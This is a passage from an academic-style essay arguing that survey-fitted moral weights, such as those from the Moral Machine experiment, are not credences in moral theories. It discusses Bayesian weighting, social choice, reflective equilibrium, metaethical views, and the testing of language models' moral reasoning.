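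If some people are better judges than others, their votes should count for more. Under Bayes' rule, each vote should be weighted by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right, so someone who is right 90% of the time counts for about as much as five people who are each right 60% of the time. Suppose 100 members of the public, each right 55% of the time, favour utilitarianism by 60 to 40, while ten philosophers, each right 70% of the time, oppose it by seven to three. The combined credence in utilitarianism is 0.65, but it falls to 0.41 if the philosophers are right 75% of the time. Which theory is favoured therefore depends on a difference in expertise that nobody knows how to measure.

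Savulescu and colleagues think it reasonable to expect more competent moral judgment from policymakers than from ordinary people. But they warn against relying on philosophers' intuitions alone, because philosophers may have highly unusual backgrounds and framing effects influence their judgments too. They therefore see no reason to exclude the public's intuitions unless someone shows they are uniquely untrustworthy. This is a sensible reason to collect public judgments, but it doesn't give a value for p.

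### From judgments about cases to theories

The calculation also assumed that people vote for theories. In most of the studies they judge cases, and reliable judgments about cases can count against both theories in a model. Suppose someone says that it is right to steer the trolley but wrong to push a person off the footbridge. Both actions are right under utilitarianism and wrong under the strict deontological theory, so each theory matches one of the two answers. A model that mixes the two theories would give each a weight of 0.5.

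A third theory could permit killing as a side effect of saving more people but forbid using someone as a means. This theory agrees with both answers. If the person judges each case correctly 80% of the time, the two answers have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the third theory is correct, and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if either of the others is. Starting from equal credences, the machine should have about 0.67 in the third theory and 0.17 in each of the others. Bayes' rule therefore clearly favours the third theory, while the mixture model produces an even split from the same two answers.

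If one person steers in 60 out of 100 dilemmas, the same mistaken belief could affect all 100 answers, so they aren't independent. A mixing probability fitted to many judgments from a few people is therefore much weaker evidence than one fitted to the same number of independent judgments. Coefficients can't enter the formula at all, because they aren't votes for a theory.

Even a single person's fitted weights don't show how confident that person is. Theisen makes this point about the parameters in process dissociation and its successors in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024). A person's sensitivity to norms may already combine how important she thinks norms are with how sure she is of that. Theisen finds the same problem in experiments by Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues, who offered participants compromises between the utilitarian and deontological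 options. Many participants took a compromise, but some may have been convinced it was the best option, while others may have been unsure which extreme was right. Only the unsure participants' choices express moral uncertainty, and the experiments can't distinguish them from the rest.

### Weights as votes

Defending public weights as fair doesn't require these assumptions about reliability. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task in aligning AI with human values is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, not to identify the true moral theory. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on how AI developers combine people's feedback, describes the task similarly. On this view, a weight of 0.6 can be a legitimate measure of influence even if the 60% are mistaken.

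The research in that survey draws on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers need the theory to decide which people should give feedback, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine it.

Savulescu and colleagues also argue that the public should have a role in making policy in a liberal democracy, so a policy's match with public preferences counts in its favour, though other considerations can outweigh it. This seems right for the rules that govern self-driving cars or kidney exchanges, since the people who answer the survey will have to live with those rules.

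However, fair influence is quite different from credence. Suppose again that 60 out of 100 people favour utilitarianism. Three changes affect the two numbers differently:

| Change | Utilitarianism's share of the vote | Credence in utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many people answer, with the same 60–40 split | Stays at 0.6 | Rises, if people are independent and better than chance |
| Someone finds a serious flaw in utilitarianism, but nobody changes their mind | Stays at 0.6 | Falls |
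| The 60 supporters turn out to have copied one another's answers | Stays at 0.6 | Falls towards its value before the survey |

The evidential and fairness approaches differ most in how they treat the minority. On the evidential calculation with p = 0.6, the theory that 40 people favour gets a credence of 0.0003 and hardly affects any decision unless its scores are enormous. As a matter of fairness, those 40 people have a claim to a substantial say, even though the other 60 have more evidence on their side.

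Treating the weights as votes also gives a machine no reason to learn more about ethics. Suppose that in the trolley case it has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, which scores steering at 4, and 0.4 in a theory that scores it at −10, while both score staying on course at 0. The machine stays on course and gets 0. If it could first find out which theory is correct, it would steer only if that were utilitarianism, for an expected score of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. It should therefore give up as much as 2.4 lives' worth of value to find out. If 0.6 and 0.4 are instead shares of influence, the machine might still check whether people have changed their minds, but learning that utilitarianism is correct would not justify ignoring the other 40%.

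Calling the weights "credences" hides these differences. An engineer who believes a machine has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism might reasonably update that credence in response to new arguments, which would take influence away from people who had not changed their minds.

### Whose votes, and which answers

Designers also can't use a fair compromise to avoid moral choices. Seth Baum argued in 2020 that anyone who bases an AI system's ethics on society's views must first decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and these decisions are themselves ethical.

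The weight a theory receives can depend on whether people or countries are counted equally. Suppose 70% of people favour utilitarianism in a country of 10 million, and 40% do in a country of 30 million. Utilitarianism gets 47.5% if every person counts equally, and 55% if the two countries do. The survey can't show whether people or countries are the right unit.

The Moral Machine data raise the same question. In the game's "Eastern" group of countries, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing people crossing legally. In the "Southern" group, the preference for sparing people of high status was nearly as strong as that for sparing the young. Savulescu and colleagues point out that a car designer who wanted to follow the strongest preferences would first have to choose between the world's preferences and those of the place where the car will drive.

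Measurement is just as difficult. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey of about 2,000 people by members of the Moral Machine group. In it, 76% said they would prefer self-driving cars to save the most lives in an unavoidable crash. But when asked to rate from 1 to 100 how willing they would be to buy particular cars, they gave 50 to a car that protected them and their family and a median of 19 to a car that would sacrifice them. The weight on saving the most lives therefore depends on whether designers ask people what they would prefer self-driving cars to do or which cars they would buy.

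Some preferences shouldn't count however many people have them. The Moral Machine didn't ask players whether they would rather save members of their own ethnic group, but smaller trolley studies have found that some people discriminate by race, class or disability. Savulescu and colleagues say policymakers must ignore such preferences. Few people would disagree, but a designer who excludes these preferences is judging which answers are acceptable, and can't make that judgment by counting how many people gave each answer.

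Designers also can't appeal to a neutral idea of fairness. Savulescu and colleagues observe that the major theories all accept that people have equal standing but interpret it differently. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally, Kantians appeal to everyone's dignity, and strict egalitarians want everyone to have an equal chance of survival. Giving each person an equal vote is another interpretation. I would be surprised if any procedure could avoid choosing one, but that doesn't make all procedures equally bad. Designers can at least state whom they included and why, so that others can object.

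### Weights as a starting point for reflection

Savulescu and colleagues reject two simple ways policymakers could respond to the Moral Machine results: building the public's preferences directly into cars, and ignoring them. The bioethicist John Harris recommends ignoring them. He calls the results useless and finds it outrageous that surveys of individual preference might decide who lives.

Their alternative builds on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, then revises either until they fit together. In the collective version, policymakers compare the public's judgments about cases, gathered through surveys, with several ethical theories. The public's judgments should have much more influence where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists have reached a consensus.

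Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, examines two of the Moral Machine preferences. The first is for saving more lives. A rescue boat can reach either one sailor or five before a storm arrives, and some egalitarians would toss a coin, because that gives all six an equal chance. In a survey by Savulescu and colleagues, 107 of 109 people chose to save the larger group rather than toss a coin. Utilitarianism supports the majority. So does a simple form of contractualism, in which people choose a rule without knowing which sailor they will be. Saving the larger group gives each a five in six chance of survival, compared with one in two under the coin toss. Since both theories agree with the public, Savulescu considers the rule highly plausible.

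The preference for the young is harder to assess. If a 20-year-old would live for another 60 years and a 60-year-old for another 20, utilitarianism and contractualism both favour the 20-year-old. But people in the survey also preferred to save younger patients who would gain no more years than older ones, for instance a 35-year-old over a 50-year-old when each would gain 20 years. Utilitarianism gives no reason for that. Savulescu suggests that the younger patient deserves more because they have had less life.

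The second example exposes a weakness in the method. When utilitarianism didn't support the public's intuition, Savulescu found another principle that did. He could equally have kept utilitarianism and concluded that the public was wrong about patients with the same number of years to gain. Two careful people could therefore start from the same survey and reach opposite policies. Savulescu acknowledges that it isn't clear how to decide whether to change the theory or the intuition, and says that this needs more work.

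Reflection still improves on using the fitted weights directly, because it can remove a prejudice that the weights contain. But it uses the fitted number mainly as evidence that an intuition is widespread enough to take seriously. In the sailors' case, 98% of people chose the larger group, and reflection produced a rule rather than a weight of 0.98. The same argument would have worked if 80% had chosen that group, and the method has no formula for how much less plausible the rule would then be.

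Changing one coefficient after reflection also leads to choices that the data can't settle. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a homeless person was worth 0.404 and an executive 0.691. If the designers decide to give both the same value, they still have to pick that value, and their choice can change who dies. Suppose a car is heading for a girl and can save her only by swerving into two homeless people. Leaving interactions aside, saving her is worth 1.291 − 0.274 = 1.017. If the designers use the homeless person's value for both groups, the two homeless people are worth 0.808 and the car swerves. If they use the executive's value, the two are worth 1.382 and the car stays on course.

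Designers could ask people to reflect before giving the judgments used to fit the weights. That would probably remove some careless answers and biases, but a share of 0.6 among reflective people would still not be a credence of 0.6. The share would also depend on who took part. Rawls wanted deliberators who know the relevant facts, are willing to reason, and can imagine the position of everyone affected, so somebody would have to judge which participants met these conditions.

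Some developers have tried to automate the reflection. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system of language models that goes through 20 steps, recording where intuitions conflict with principles and how it resolves each conflict. The developers say the system doesn't establish moral truth, and present it as a procedure whose reasons a person can inspect and challenge.

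### If moral truth depends on attitudes

The objection to using shares as credences has so far relied on moral realism, the view that a moral theory could be correct even if everyone rejected it. Some philosophers instead think that moral truth depends on what people value. On that view, survey results seem much closer to the information an AI system needs.

Cultural relativists hold that moral truth varies with a society's values. In a simple version of this view, the correct theory for a society is whichever one most of its members accept. A survey is then direct evidence about moral truth, and people only need to be reliable judges of their own values. But the share of people who accept a theory is still not the right credence in it. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen people accept utilitarianism, and all population shares were equally likely beforehand, the probability that most of the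 population accepts it is about 0.98. If three out of five do, the probability is about 0.66. With a large enough sample, an AI system should become almost certain of the majority's theory, even if the majority is only 51%.

Individual relativists hold that moral truth can differ from one person to another. On this view, the population share does become a credence. If utilitarianism is correct for 60% of people and the machine is serving a user it knows nothing about, it should have a credence of 0.6 that utilitarianism is correct for that user. This is the most natural reading of Martinho and colleagues' claim that a share is the probability that a random person adheres to a theory, but it doesn't suit their application. A transport policy affects everyone at once, so the machine would need a fair way to choose between theories it knows are correct for different people, rather than a way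 to handle uncertainty about which theory is correct for one person.

On more demanding versions, moral truth depends on what people would value if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. People's current answers are then only evidence of those values. The reliability problem returns, because a survey can't show which answers people would still give after reflection.

Non-cognitivists regard moral judgments as expressions of attitudes such as desires or intentions, not as beliefs that can be true or false. On this view, it is hard to say what a credence in a moral theory could be. MacAskill and colleagues consider the existence of moral uncertainty a serious problem for non-cognitivism. Theisen describes a reply by Nicholas Makins, who interprets moral uncertainty as ambivalence, a conflict between attitudes. Coefficients might describe ambivalence quite well, since they show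 how strongly opposing considerations influence a choice. But, as with the compromises in Guzmán's experiments, someone who is torn and someone who has settled on a middle position could have the same coefficients.

### How lay people understand moral uncertainty

Theisen tested which of these views matches how people without training in philosophy think about moral doubt. In the first of two studies, 182 people, recruited through German universities, imagined someone who was uncertain about a moral question, such as whether a state may limit immigration. They then chose the best interpretation of that uncertainty from four options. In the second study, 183 people, recruited through universities and websites that list online studies, chose from reworded options. The percentages are shares of all answers about issues that participants classed as moral.

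| What the person is uncertain about | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is objectively correct | 20.2% | 11.8% |
| Which answer their society considers correct | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| What their own view is | 22.9% | 37.7% |
| Nothing that could be correct: they have conflicting feelings or attitudes | 34.8% | 16.6% |

The first interpretation was the least popular in both studies, though participants who gave realist answers in separate tasks were more likely to choose it. When participants in the second study said how they would reduce their own uncertainty, 35.6% of answers were to reflect on their own views, 33.3% to listen to experts (for example from science or philosophy), 19.0% to listen to opinions in society, and 8.9% to follow a gut feeling.

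The shares aren't very stable. The share of interpretations in terms of conflicting feelings halved after Theisen reworded that option to clarify that the uncertainty wasn't about which answer was correct. The participants were also mostly young and well educated, with average ages of 25 and 29. Theisen acknowledges that some may have been thinking about factual questions, such as the effects of immigration.

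Still, the results weaken the case for treating survey answers as testimony about moral facts. Most participants didn't think of moral doubt as doubt about such facts, so when they answer a dilemma they may be reporting what they or their society value. This removes one reason to expect their answers to be reliable, which is that they are at least trying to find the objectively right answer. The answers could still be reliable, since people can respond to something without having a correct account of it.

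These studies don't show that moral realism is probably false. The share of people who reject realism is not the probability that it is false, just as the share who judge as utilitarians is not the probability that utilitarianism is true.

Two other projects in Theisen's dissertation are relevant to how people might regard a machine with moral credences. With Markus Germar, he developed a questionnaire that separates doubt about facts from doubt about values, and tested it on 402 people who each judged eight scenarios. Vague information mainly raised doubt about facts and conflicts of values mainly raised doubt about values, though each also somewhat affected the other kind of doubt. So people do experience moral uncertainty, and researchers can ask about it directly instead of inferring it from choices.

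He and James Andow asked 251 people to judge agents who sincerely believed they were doing the right thing but did something the participant considered wrong. Learning about this belief didn't reduce blame overall. Even when the agent had examined the belief carefully and had only misleading evidence, blame fell no more than in a control condition. If people judge machines and their designers in the same way, they are unlikely to excuse a harmful decision on the grounds that it followed correctly from the machine's credences.

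### Verdicts and reasons

Another response to moral disagreement is to stop looking for the right number. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts on cases, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and ten checked whether a verdict fell within a reasonable range.

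They object that, outside extreme cases, researchers can't obtain a true answer to use as the standard, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. A researcher who wants a single standard has to combine people's judgments, and different methods of combining them give different results. The combined judgments may even contradict one another, a problem for which Snoswell and colleagues cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit. Here is an example with three people who are each consistent:

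| | The patient is responsible for his illness | Patients responsible for their illness should get lower priority | This patient should get lower priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Finn | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A machine that adopted the majority's view on each question would hold a position that none of the three could defend.

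Reasonable disagreement doesn't prove that there is no correct answer, though. Experts can reasonably disagree about an unsolved mathematical problem that has a definite solution. MacAskill and colleagues start from similar disagreement and conclude that people should divide their confidence between moral views. But both arguments count against treating the majority's answer as correct.

Snoswell and colleagues instead want models to be reasonable. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. People can then predict what it will do and cooperate with it, even if they would have decided differently. They also recommend testing models on long, unedited streams of information. In their view, a typical dilemma presents only the morally relevant facts, so 99% of the model's work is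 already done. Researchers estimate moral weights from dilemmas like these, so a machine with perfectly accurate weights might still fail to notice that a situation raises a moral question.

This standard doesn't avoid the problem of whose views count, since someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. But it requires less agreement than assigning credences does. People who disagree about whether a 30-year-old or a 50-year-old should get a kidney may still agree that both answers are reasonable and that choosing by race isn't.

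Fitted weights could help a machine meet the demand for consistency, because fixed weights give the same result in the same case. They do much less to meet the demand for reasons. Snoswell and colleagues want a model's justification to be the actual basis of its verdict, and none of the 69 papers tested for this. If a machine allocates kidneys using weights from a survey and a patient asks why someone else came first, the true explanation is that enough respondents chose that way. The patient could accept this if he thought the survey was a fair way to decide, but it gives him no reason to believe the decision was morally correct.
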